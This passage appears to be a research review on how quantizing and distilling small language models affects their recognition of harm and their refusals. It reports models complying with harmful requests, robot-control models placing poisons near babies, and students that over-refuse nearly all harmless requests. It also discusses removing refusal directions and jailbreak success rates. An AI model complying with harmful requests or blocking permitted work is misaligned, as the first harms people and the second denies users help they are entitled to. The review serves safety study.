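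Poisoning was the hardest category in LBJ-Bench. When told to put a closed bottle of medicine or cleaner next to food or within reach of a baby or kitten, the models refused only 6.7% of the time and caused harm 61.1% of the time. They mentioned the hazard in 7.8% of these attempts. Across all categories, in about half of the attempts that ended in harm, the models mentioned neither the hazard nor the potential victim. In another 16.3%, they identified a danger but went ahead, sometimes while guarding against the wrong one. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, placed medicine beside a baby while taking care not to touch the baby.

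All twelve of these models are too large for a phone. Gemma 4, one of the smallest, has 31 billion weights. It judged 93.8% of the instructions risky but never refused one. It caused harm only 16.5% of the time because it usually failed at the task.

LBJ-Bench includes smaller models trained to control robot arms directly, such as π0.5, which builds on a vision-language model with 3 billion weights. These models cannot refuse in words, and they almost never refused by holding still. π0.5 caused harm in only 19.0% of its attempts, mostly because it could not do what the instruction asked. After Chang and colleagues trained it on safe demonstrations of similar tasks, it completed more of the safe scenes, but its harm rate rose to 34.6%.

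## Does quantization remove recognition or refusal?

Researchers usually test a model at 16 bits per weight, but a phone usually runs a version with about 4. Rounding the weights could damage the model's ability to recognize harm, its tendency to refuse, or its ability to write sensibly on any topic. A rise in harmful answers doesn't show which of these was damaged.

### Rounding a single weight

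Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest value on a coarse grid. Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.7 to 0.7, and one of them is 0.234. At 8 bits, a simple method puts 127 steps on each side of zero, so each step is 0.7/127, or about 0.0055. The weight is 42.45 steps from zero and rounds to 42 steps, or 0.2315, an error of about 1%. At 4 bits there are only 7 steps on each side, so each step is 0.1. The weight rounds to 0.2, an error of about 15%, and any weight between −0.05 and 0.05 becomes zero.

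The largest weight in the group sets the step size. If one weight were 2.8, a 4-bit step would be 0.4, and a weight of 0.234 would round to 0.4. Quantization methods therefore usually give each small block of weights its own scale.

GGUF is a file format for llama.cpp, which much of the software for running models at home relies on. The usual GGUF versions of a model round the weights block by block, keeping each close to its original value, and many use extra bits for the layers that rounding damages most. The number in a version's name, such as the 4 in Q4_K_M, is roughly the number of bits per weight.

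GPTQ tries to preserve what each layer computes on some sample texts. If X holds the activations entering a layer and W holds its weights, GPTQ looks for rounded weights Ŵ that keep this error small:

‖WX − ŴX‖²

After rounding 0.234 down to 0.2, it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to make up the difference.

AWQ uses sample texts to find the weights that multiply the largest activations, because rounding errors in those weights do the most damage. It scales those weights up before rounding and scales the activations down to match. For example, a weight of 0.234 would round to 0.2 on the 4-bit grid, an error of 0.034. Doubling it first gives 0.468, which rounds to 0.5. Halving the activation then makes the effective weight 0.25, which reduces the error to 0.016.

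*Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) used 128 sample texts for each of these two methods. Neither method is designed to preserve refusals. If the samples contain no harmful requests, the calculation does nothing to preserve how the model responds to them.

### Good text, fewer refusals

Developers often check a quantized model by testing whether it still writes well. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether good writing is also a sign of safety. The study covered six models with 1 to 7 billion weights, in 51 combinations of model and format that included a high-precision baseline for each model. In nine of the quantized versions, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, while text quality improved or fell by less than 2 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits. The table shows the change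 in refusal rate for those seven, with the change in text quality in brackets.

| Model | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −61.8 (+8.3) | −68.2 (+8.5) |
| Phi-2 (2.8B) | Not tested | −55.5 (+3.2) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −22.7 (−0.8) | −20.9 (0.0) |
| Mistral 7B | −15.9 (−1.5) | −12.3 (−0.3) |

The other two were Llama 3.2 1B in a 3-bit GGUF format, which lost 14 points, and Qwen2.5 7B in a 2-bit GGUF format, which lost 12.

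The number of bits can't explain this pattern. According to an AI judge, refusal rates changed by at most 2.7 points in GGUF versions with 4 to 8 bits. The largest GGUF change was 8 points at 3 bits and 16 at 2 bits, compared with 57 under AWQ and 51 under GPTQ. But AWQ and GPTQ didn't harm every model in this way. Neither seems to have harmed Qwen2.5 7B, and Qwen2.5 1.5B lost text quality along with safety, which an ordinary quality check would catch.

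Rounding may not explain all of the difference between formats. Kadadekar ran the GGUF versions in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ versions in others, and differences in how the programs format prompts could also change refusals. Each model also had only one AWQ and one GPTQ version, and versions made with other sample texts might have given different results.

The refusal counts are uncertain too. The table's counts are based on wording, and the versions that lost the most refusals also tended to stop using their stock opening phrases, so a model that refused in new words could look as if it had complied. The judge's figures confirm that large losses occurred, but they weaken the evidence for a loss in the 3-bit Llama, since they show no change above 8 points in that format. The two ways of counting differed by 65 points for one GGUF version of Mistral 7B, so Mistral's modest losses are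 also doubtful. Kadadekar did not count refusals of harmless requests, so the results don't show how selectivity changed.

### What an almost unchanged direction shows

Kadadekar also compared the refusal direction inside the models before and after quantization with AWQ and GPTQ. The cosine similarity between the two directions stayed above 0.97 in every version, which means they differed by less than about 14 degrees. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine similarity near 0.

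Recognition seems to have survived quantization, because even in the versions that had mostly stopped refusing, the average harmful prompt still differed from the average harmless one in nearly the same way as before. If so, the failure occurs between recognizing the harm and refusing.

But the angle doesn't show how far apart the two averages are, or how widely individual prompts scatter around them. Suppose harmful and harmless scores follow two normal distributions of equal variance, with averages 3 standard deviations apart. If rounding halves that distance without changing the direction, the cosine is 1, but the AUC falls from 0.98 to 0.86 and the best possible selectivity falls from 87 points to 55. Zhao and colleagues also found that models represent harm and refusal separately, so a refusal direction is an indirect measure of recognition.

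Kadadekar found that the cosine of the angle also did not differ detectably between versions that lost refusals and versions that kept them. Rounding errors were 1.39 times as large in neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts as in other neurons, but this was true of both groups of versions.

*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found that the refusal direction came from a different position in some pruned models, which developers shrink by deleting weights, but not in quantized ones. This supports the idea that quantization leaves the direction largely unchanged.

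### Counting safety words before the answer

A team at HSE University in Russia came closer to measuring recognition itself. Prosvirnin and colleagues compared 313 harmful requests with 320 harmless ones that sound alarming. Their method has four steps:

1. Give the model a prompt and stop just before it writes the first word of its answer.
2. At each layer, convert the activations into a ranking of words that the model is ready to use. The conversion relies on an estimate of how a small change at that layer carries through to the last one.
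3. Take the top 100 words at each layer and count those on a list of 170 safety words.
4. Add up the counts from all layers to get the prompt's score, then calculate the AUC.

The table shows the results for the four ordinary models at 16 and 4 bits, with selectivity in points.

| Model | AUC: 16 bits | 4 bits | Harmful answers: 16 bits | 4 bits | Selectivity: 16 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
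| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.895 | 0.854 | 20.4% | 18.8% | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.973 | 0.969 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 67.8 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.979 | 0.973 | 6.7% | 5.4% | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.975 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 81.1 | 81.2 |

At 8 bits, the AUC of these models barely changed. At 4 bits, only the 1.7-billion-weight model's AUC fell noticeably, by 0.041. That model still did not give more harmful answers, and its selectivity rose slightly. An AUC of 0.854 allows a selectivity of up to 71 points (assuming a concave curve), and the model reached only 37, so it could lose some recognition without becoming less selective.

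The researchers also counted words associated with complying, such as "sure" and "step". At 4 bits, these words shifted toward harmful prompts in all three Qwen models. The researchers regard this shift as the main weakness of quantized models, but harmful answers did not increase in any of the three, and polite refusals also often contain such words.

The method's main weakness is that its safety words include refusal words, such as "cannot" and "apologize", so a high score may mean only that the model is about to refuse. The score may also reflect how the model usually opens its answers. Qwen3 4B SafeRL, a version with extra safety training, had an AUC of 0.976. It almost never refuses outright, but it opens its answers to dangerous questions by pointing out that the request is illegal.

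A separate list of 84 harm words, such as "weapon" and "poison", avoids the refusal words, but its AUC was only 0.381 for the 1.7-billion-weight model. This means that harm words appeared more often for harmless prompts, which could easily happen when the researchers have chosen those prompts for their alarming vocabulary. Very few harm words appeared at all, about one for each harmful prompt and two for each harmless one, across all the model's layers. At 4 bits the AUC fell by only 0.004, but a measure that works this badly at 16 bits can't show whether recognition survived.

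### Asking quantized models to judge harm

In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) tested recognition more directly by asking models to label 9,000 online comments as toxic or not. They tested five models with 2.7 to 7 billion weights on this task and four unrelated to toxicity. Quantization usually lowered accuracy by 1 to 4%. The exception in toxicity detection was Llama 2 7B, which lost 14% at 4 bits. Llama may have become worse at telling toxic comments from harmless ones, or it may only have started to favor one answer, since accuracy also depends on the model's cutoff for calling a comment toxic.

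*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) tested models' judgment with multiple-choice questions about safety, and their behavior by having an AI judge rate their answers to 1,067 provocative questions. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, including a version from which developers had removed the refusal direction. QUIK, QuIP# and AQLM are newer quantization methods.

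| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Safety questions answered correctly | Answers rated safe |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 73.9% | 93.1% |
| 16 bits, refusal direction removed | 73.9% | 63.3% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 72.5% | 89.5% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 74.6% | 93.3% |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 63.3% | 84.4% |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 59.8% | 89.0% |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 54.7% | 84.3% |

Removing the refusal direction reduced the model's safe answers by 30 points but didn't impair its ability to recognize harm. This makes it more likely that the low AUC Prosvirnin and colleagues found in a similarly altered Qwen3 4B was due to missing refusal words rather than a loss of recognition.

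By contrast, quantization to 2 bits damaged judgment as well as refusal. Llama's judgment fell by 14 to 19 points, while its safe answers fell by only 4 to 9. Mistral 7B lost 3 to 8 points of judgment and 7 to 15 points of safe answers, so the balance depends on the model.

The multiple-choice score is an imperfect measure of recognition, because answering the questions also requires reading and reasoning. On questions about illegal activities, the Llama model without a refusal direction scored 70.5% and the original scored 46.4%, so a tendency to refuse may interfere with the answers.

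### Harmful answers and broken ones

A quantized model can appear to comply when it is producing nonsense. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested Qwen3 1.7B on 450 requests that it should refuse. At 4 bits, compliance rose from 56.7% to 77.6%, but the share of incoherent answers, judged by how often they repeated three-word sequences, also rose from 3% to 42%. Asked for the meanest possible insult, the model kept repeating that it was not "insinuating" anyone. The model's score on a programming test fell from 41.5% to 9.2%, so this 4-bit version was broken in general.

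That may be why Prosvirnin and colleagues found no rise in harmful answers from the same model at 4 bits. They used a different rounding method, and their grader scores how harmful an answer's content is, so nonsense should get a low score. Under AWQ, the 1.7-billion-weight model in the other study stayed mostly coherent, and its compliance rose by only 3.6 points.

Agnihotri and colleagues found less damage in Qwen3 4B, which stayed coherent at 4 bits. Its compliance with harmful requests rose from 14.7% to 19.0%, which could be chance with only 300 requests. Its deception rate rose from 42.7% to 53.7%, which is less likely to be chance. The deception test contains more morally ambiguous requests, so a small shift in the model's behavior could change more of its answers.

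Broken text can also make a model look safer. Xu and colleagues found that heavily pruned models scored close to zero for toxicity because they no longer wrote recognizable language. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that quantized models mostly wrote less toxic text and that shorter answers were not the main reason. Neither result shows that a model became better at recognizing toxicity.

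An average refusal rate can also hide changes in individual answers. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) quantized the cache, which is the model's working memory of the conversation, but not the weights. On 320 harmful requests, 4-bit quantization lowered Mistral 7B's refusal rate only from 35.6% to 33.4%. But the study's figures imply that about 23 of its 114 refusals turned into compliance, while about 16 other requests became refusals. If rounding adds noise, answers to requests near the cutoff would be expected to change in both directions. At 2 bits, the changes were no longer balanced, and Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate fell from 72.8% to 13.4%.

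### Other languages and dialects

Quantization might do more harm in languages with less training data. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (Marie and Fujita, 2025) tested translation in 55 languages with five models of 1.7 to 70 billion weights. Quantization to 4 bits often preserved quality in high-resource languages and in large models, but quality dropped significantly in low-resource languages, especially at 2 bits. GGUF was the most consistent of the four quantization methods tested. Calibrating with sample texts in the matching language helped mainly at very low precision.

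*How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024) found that automatic tests showed more damage in languages with non-Latin scripts. Human reviewers also noticed damage that the tests missed. The models had 8 to 103 billion weights, so the results provide little direct evidence about phone models. Still, a model that loses part of the meaning of a Khmer sentence could lose the part that makes the sentence harmful.

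Xu and colleagues compared how well Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights predict African American English and standard English. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Perplexity was higher for African American English, and compression raised it for both without narrowing the gap. Even with half its weights deleted, a model still predicted standard English better than the intact model predicted African American English. These results don't show how well the intact or compressed models distinguish an insult from a friendly remark.

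In voice assistants, quantization can also damage the speech recognizer, and a word it gets wrong never reaches the language model. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) tested OpenAI's Whisper speech recognizer on seven English accents. Quantizing the smallest version to 4 bits raised its word error rate by 5.5 percentage points for Canadian speakers and by 13.2 for African speakers. The next larger version's error rate rose by just under 3 points for both groups, so the unequal effect may be limited to very small recognizers.

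None of these studies measured harm recognition or refusal before and after quantization. The closest evidence comes from Meta's compressed guard model, which raised more false alarms than the uncompressed one in most languages other than English. But Meta had also removed layers from that model, so quantization may not be the cause.

### Repairing a quantized model

Developers can restore many of the lost refusals. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same prompts to the original model and its quantized version, then uses direct preference optimization to train the quantized version to prefer the original's answers. To limit side effects, it changes only the weights that matter most for safety. It estimates a weight's importance by multiplying the weight by the gradient of the model's prediction error, which approximates how much the error would change without that weight.

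The table shows how often Llama 2 7B complied with harmful requests at each precision. The original model complied 0.3% of the time. QLoRA combines quantization with fine-tuning.

| Method | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | 10.5% | 17.4% | 29.5% | 38.6% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 67.3% | 82.0% |
| Q-resafe | 1.6% | 1.8% | 5.9% | 12.4% |

QLoRA did almost as much damage at 8 bits as at 4, so most of it probably came from the fine-tuning. AWQ involves no fine-tuning, so its results are better evidence of the effect of rounding.

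The repair also suggests that the 4-bit model retained information about what is harmful. The training prompts came from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, so they taught the model little or nothing about harm and could hardly have restored that information if quantization had erased it. The training probably reconnected the existing information to refusal. The repair worked less well at 2 bits, where more of the information may be gone.

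Chen and colleagues also tried a version without training, which keeps the most important weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. They tested it with settings that make a model's answers more random and less safe. Under one of these settings, the original Llama complied with 29.8% of harmful requests, the AWQ version with 37.1%, and the repaired version with 30.6%. The repaired version could need much more memory, though. If they treated 60% of the weights as important, which is their default, the model would average about 11 bits per weight. A 3-billion-weight model would then take about 4.2 GB instead of 1.5 GB.

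Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, build a repair into the rounding itself. They train a simple classifier at each layer of the original model to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. When they quantize a fine-tuned copy, they choose the rounding settings so that harmless prompts keep nearly the same activations, while harmful ones move further toward the harmful side. With w and b as the classifier's weights and offset, and ĥ as the activations after quantization, the penalty for a harmful prompt is

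log(1 + exp(−(w · ĥ + b)))

which shrinks as the prompt moves in that direction. In copies of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on data with up to 20% harmful examples, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 37.3% to 7.6%, and accuracy on other tasks fell by less than a point. This repaired damage from fine-tuning, and the models had 8 bits per weight, so it doesn't show that the method would repair damage from 4-bit rounding.

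### What would settle the question

In English, models of 1 to 7 billion weights lose little refusal when quantized to GGUF formats with at least 4 bits. AWQ and GPTQ at 4 bits can remove most of it, as they did in Llama 3.2 1B, but recognition more likely than not survives. At 2 bits, models of 7 and 8 billion weights also get worse at judging harm. Conclusions are least certain for the smallest models, because Qwen3 1.7B lost a little measured recognition under one 4-bit method and much of its general ability under another.

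There is still no measurement of recognition in a model whose refusals have collapsed. Kadadekar found such models but measured only the angle of the refusal direction. Prosvirnin and colleagues measured recognition as an AUC, but only in models that still refused.

Llama 3.2 1B would be a good test case. Researchers could quantize it with AWQ, GPTQ and a 4-bit GGUF format, then convert the rounded weights back to 16-bit. The rounding errors would remain, but every version could run in the same software. For each version, the researchers would measure selectivity on harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, as well as the AUC of two classifiers, one trained on the original model's activations and one on the quantized version's.

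If both AUCs stay high while selectivity falls, quantization has damaged refusal and left recognition intact. If only the newly trained classifier does well, the model still represents the harm, but in a changed form that its refusal mechanism may no longer detect. If both do badly, recognition is probably gone, and restoring refusals with ordinary conversations won't be enough. Repeating the test with several sets of sample texts would show how much the result depends on the choice of texts. To cover other languages, researchers could repeat Aziz and colleagues' AUC measurements in 23 languages before and after quantization, replacing the everyday instructions with look-alikes written by native speakers.

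## What does a student model learn about harm from its teacher?

Many developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one before rounding its weights, which is usually the last step in fitting it onto a phone. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes how Alibaba made Qwen3 8B this way. The model learned to reason from its 235-billion-weight teacher, without the reinforcement learning that the teacher went through.

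A student can learn to refuse from its teacher's refusals without learning to recognize harm, because "I can't help with that" is the same sentence whether the teacher detected an insult, a poison or just a suspicious word.

### Matching probabilities and imitating answers

In one form of distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, combine this with ordinary training on reference answers. For each token, the student tries to minimize

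L = (1 − α) · (−log p_S(y)) + α · Σ p_T(v) log(p_T(v) / p_S(v))

Here p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, y is the next token of the reference answer, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The parameter α divides the weight between the reference answer and the teacher, and Budathoki and colleagues set it to 0.5.

Suppose a user asks for the welcome message with "sinkie" in every line. The teacher gives "Sorry" a 70% chance of being the first word and "Welcome" 30%, while the student gives them 20% and 80%. The sum is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.2) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.8), or about 0.58. It is zero only when the two models give the same probabilities. The student also learns from the teacher's 30% for "Welcome" that the request is borderline.

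In the other form, the student imitates the teacher's written answers. Its training data includes "Sorry, I can't help with that" but not how likely the teacher was to write the message instead. Developers can use this form with commercial models whose probabilities are hidden.

Either the teacher or the student can write the training text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and is trained to match the teacher's token probabilities on them, so it gets feedback on its own mistakes.

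### Copying the refusal without the reason

If every training prompt is harmful and every answer is a refusal, a student can fit the data perfectly by refusing everything. Adding harmless prompts should force the student to learn to distinguish them from harmful ones, but this can also fail.

In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) trained Qwen3 1.7B on 6,000 requests, half of them harmful, with Qwen3 8B as the teacher. They used two versions of on-policy distillation, one that compared the models token by token and one that compared their probabilities for whole answers. The teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless requests, but the student trained with the whole-answer comparison refused nearly all requests, harmful or harmless, so its selectivity was close to zero. Token-by-token training moved the student's refusal rates toward the teacher's on both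 kinds of request. Whole-answer training also caused over-refusal in Gemma 3 4B.

The cause is that refusals are short and formulaic. Once an answer starts with "Sorry", the student and teacher will probably agree on the rest, whereas a helpful answer gives them hundreds of chances to disagree. Strauss and colleagues prove that whole-answer training is equivalent to following a distorted teacher, which gives each token v a weight of

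p_T(v) · exp(−D(v))

where D(v) measures how much the two models' continuations differ after v. Suppose the teacher would refuse a harmless request 20% of the time. If D is 0 after "Sorry" and 5 after "Sure", the weights are 0.2 and 0.8 × 0.0067, and the distorted teacher refuses 97% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) The student has then learned which answer is easiest to copy.

Token-by-token training can be slow to teach the student something new if developers swap p_T and p_S in the sum, as many do. The swapped formula is slow to raise the probability of any token to which the student assigns a very low probability. Strauss and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight student to use programming tools released after the student was. With the original formula, the student soon named the right tool about as often as its teacher did, but with the swapped formula it learned much more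 slowly. A student that has never seen "sinkie" used as an insult might have the same trouble, though Strauss and colleagues did not test harms.

### Losing refusals while learning harmless tasks

Developers usually distill models to make them more useful, not safer. Budathoki and colleagues distilled three student models on Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 harmless instructions and answers. Each student had already received safety training, and its teacher was a model from the same developer with 7 to 9 billion weights.

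They also trained two versions of each student, one with the chat template and one without. The template is the set of special markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Both versions used it in the main test. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each student answered on two safety benchmarks.

| Student | Benchmark | Before | Distilled without template | Distilled with template |
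|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

Every student distilled with the template became less safe on both benchmarks. Distilling without it prevented most of the loss of safety in Gemma and Qwen, though these students followed instructions somewhat less well. But the protection depends on how people use the model. In a test that also omitted the template, the Gemma student distilled without it answered 41.0% of the SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 19.9% before distillation.

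The teacher may not have caused all of this loss of safety. Training on Dolly's reference answers, with the template but no teacher, reduced safety about as much for Qwen on both benchmarks and for Gemma on SORRY-Bench. On HarmBench, however, Llama and Gemma were clearly less safe with a teacher. Llama answered 39.8% of the requests with a teacher and 22.5% without one, while Gemma answered 19.6% with and 13.3% without. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports a similar loss of safety in models distilled to improve their reasoning.

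Budathoki and colleagues' results suggest that the combination of the teacher's and student's templates matters most, although they argue that the student's does. Gemma answered 51.4% of the SORRY-Bench requests when both used the template, 18.3% when only the student did, and 16.9% when only the teacher did.

Distillation with the template also reduced the distance between the students' average activations on harmful requests and on Dolly's harmless ones, by 52% in Gemma, 30% in Qwen and 9% in Llama. Gemma and Qwen may therefore have lost some ability to recognize harm. In Llama, distillation without the template slightly increased the distance, yet harmful answers on HarmBench more than doubled, which looks more like a loss of refusal without a loss of recognition.

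The distance is only a rough guide to recognition because it ignores how widely individual prompts scatter, and because the harmless prompts came from the training data and differ in topic from the harmful ones. Budathoki and colleagues did not test whether the students refused harmless requests, so the change in selectivity is also unknown.

### Learning refusals from a safer teacher

Distillation can make a student model less safe even when it is meant to make it safer. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to o1-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, and trained three students to imitate its answers. They tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, also in ten languages. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of these. The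 table shows the students' rates, including those of versions trained only on the teacher's simplest refusals.

| Student | Before | Trained on all answers | Trained on simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Repeated runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's could be due to chance. Updating all of Gemma's weights instead of a small added set did nearly as much harm (19.8%). All three students also got worse at school mathematics, by about 5 to 8 points.

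Zhang and colleagues propose three causes, one of which is the teacher's "boundary" answers, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully instead of refusing outright. A language model judge classified about a third of the answers as boundary answers. A student might learn from them to discuss the subject without learning which details to leave out.

The researchers tested only one possible cause, the boundary answers, by training students on the simple refusals alone. That training set was much smaller, which could explain some of the reduced damage, but not why Llama and Qwen became safer than they were at the start. The boundary answers therefore probably contributed to the damage. However, the students may also have started refusing more requests of every kind. They did not refuse everything, since they still solved most of the mathematics problems they had solved before, but nobody tested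 them on harmless requests that sound harmful.

Another proposed cause is that students exaggerate their teacher's mistakes. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) offers some support. In its experiments, students that had clearly learned from the teacher often picked up its errors more than its correct answers. The experiments used image, audio and very small text models, and none tested refusal. Zhang and colleagues could look for the same effect by checking whether their students fail on the prompts that o1-mini got wrong.

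The last proposed cause is that training on a narrow task overwrites earlier learning. The lower mathematics scores fit this explanation, but they stayed low after training on simple refusals, even in the two students that had become safer. General forgetting therefore can't fully explain the loss of safety.

Qwen's results in Swahili, which was not among the training languages, suggest that distillation can also increase unsafe answers by improving comprehension. Before distillation, 87% of Qwen's Swahili answers were incoherent or irrelevant. After distillation, that share fell, and the share of unsafe answers rose by about the same amount. Some of the earlier answers were evidently safe only because Qwen had not understood the prompts.

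### A teacher that can't tell hazards apart

Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, borrow from statistical physics to model what a student can gain from its teacher. Let R be the chance that a model answers an ordinary request and S the chance that it refuses a hazardous one. Selectivity is then R + S − 1. According to the model,

logit(R) + logit(S) = K

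where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). K describes how well the model's responses distinguish the two kinds of request. A general increase in caution raises S and lowers R but leaves K unchanged. At K = 3.47, a model can answer 85% of ordinary requests and refuse 85% of hazardous ones, a selectivity of 70 points.

In distillation, the teacher pulls the student toward answering or refusing each kind of request. If m is the teacher's chance of answering minus its chance of refusing, and γ is how closely the student follows, the pull is

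B = 2 artanh(m · tanh γ)

The student's K rises by the pull on ordinary requests minus the pull on hazardous ones. For example, if γ = 1 and the student starts with K = 1, its selectivity is at most 24 points. A teacher that answers 95% of ordinary requests and refuses 90% of hazardous ones raises that limit to 77 points, or to 58 if it refuses only half of the hazardous requests. A teacher that refuses ordinary and hazardous requests equally often adds nothing to K and only makes the student more cautious. The increase in the student's K can never exceed the teacher's K.

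Du and colleagues extend this to chains in which each student teaches a smaller one. At each step, the new student's smaller capacity lowers K, while the teacher's influence raises it. K falls to zero or settles at a stable level, depending on which effect is stronger. In some conditions, it stays above zero only if the original teacher's K was high enough.

These claims about distillation are theoretical. Du and colleagues tested only the formula linking R, S and K, using 12 points read off a published graph for a version of Llama 3 8B with an adjustable tendency to refuse. The formula fit well, with K staying between 3.2 and 3.8 as the refusal rate on answerable questions varied from 8% to 63%. A version trained on contrast cases had a higher average K, 4.47, but its values varied more, from 3.3 to 4.9. Neither version was a student in a distillation experiment.

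A result in *SafeSteer* (2026) conflicts with the prediction that students inherit their teacher's caution. The teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but its students did not refuse too much. SafeSteer uses localized distillation, while Du and colleagues assume that the teacher influences every response. K is also estimated from refusals, so a low value could mean that a model recognizes hazards but fails to act on them.

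### Opening sentences that decide the answer

A reasoning model writes out its thoughts before it answers, which gives a student more to learn from than a bare refusal, but also more wording to copy. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied models trained on about 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. They took opening sentences from the reasoning of the 8-billion-parameter Llama student and had the model continue from each one 15 times.

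When given a request for how to commit identity theft with stolen credit cards, the student nearly always complied if the reasoning began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", with an average compliance score of 0.98 out of 1. When the reasoning began "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the score was 0.00. Both sentences name the crime, so the difference can't come from the student failing to notice the subject. Another student of the same teacher, a 7-billion-weight model based on Qwen, scored 1.00 with the first opening and 0.13 with the second.

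Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the two students may have inherited this pattern from their teacher, but they did not test a similar model with a different teacher. They also chose requests to which the Llama student's answers varied widely, so the opening probably matters less for most requests. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety rules, the decision formed more gradually.

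*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found risky patterns in teacher reasoning collected for distillation. Some passages never recognized the harm in a request. Others acknowledged the harm and then supplied harmful details, or decided to refuse and answered anyway. Training on these last two patterns can teach a student to ignore harm it has recognized.

### Teaching the reasons

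Better teaching material can help even very small students. In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model the relevant safety policy and had it reason about 10,000 harmful prompts. They discarded any harmful answers and trained students on the remaining reasoning and final answers, without the policy. They then trained the students to reason only about the kinds of jailbreak that had worked on them before, and to answer other requests directly. The table shows how often disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection succeeded.

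| Student | Original | Trained on refusals only | EASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.8% | 23.3% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 46.7% | 18.5% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5% | 12.7% | 3.4% |

Training on refusals alone used the same harmful prompts and final answers as training with reasoning, so the reasoning probably accounts for most of the extra benefit. The best teacher was a 14-billion-parameter model that had itself learned from DeepSeek-R1. It worked better than both DeepSeek-R1 and an ordinary 72-billion-parameter model, perhaps because a small student can't follow very complex reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter teacher reasoned too poorly to be useful.

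The students reasoned about roughly 80% of the WildJailbreak requests. They did not reason about any of the ordinary test questions, so they still answered those quickly. But the prompts that taught them to reason were all harmful, and Shi and colleagues did not test them on harmless requests written like jailbreaks, so the students may have learned to recognize elaborate role-play instead of harm.

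*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of the 7-billion-weight Qwen student of DeepSeek-R1. Both responded safely to every openly harmful request. But when they had to piece the harmful goal together from scattered parts, 18% of one version's responses and 45% of the other's were unsafe.

Some students may not need a teacher's reasons. *R1-ACT* (2025) argues that reasoning models already have enough safety knowledge and only need training to use it, so it trains them to state whether a request is harmful before answering. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trains models on safety reasoning they generated themselves. For Qwen3 8B, this lowered the average of three harmful-answer rates and one over-refusal rate from 19.6% to 4.5%. If an outside teacher isn't necessary, distillation may work partly by training the student to use knowledge about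 harm that it already has.

On-policy distillation can also help a student keep refusing harmful requests after further training. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distilled a 1.7-billion-weight teacher, whose developers had included safety material in its original training text, into an ordinary model of the same size. They then trained the student on harmless mathematics. Its rate of harmful answers rose to 5.2%, compared with 14.2% after ordinary safety training and 15.5% when the student had imitated text written by the teacher. The method also helped Llama students with 3 and 8 billion weights, but less. For the 1.7-billion-weight student, the advantage disappeared when at least a fifth of the later training data was harmful.

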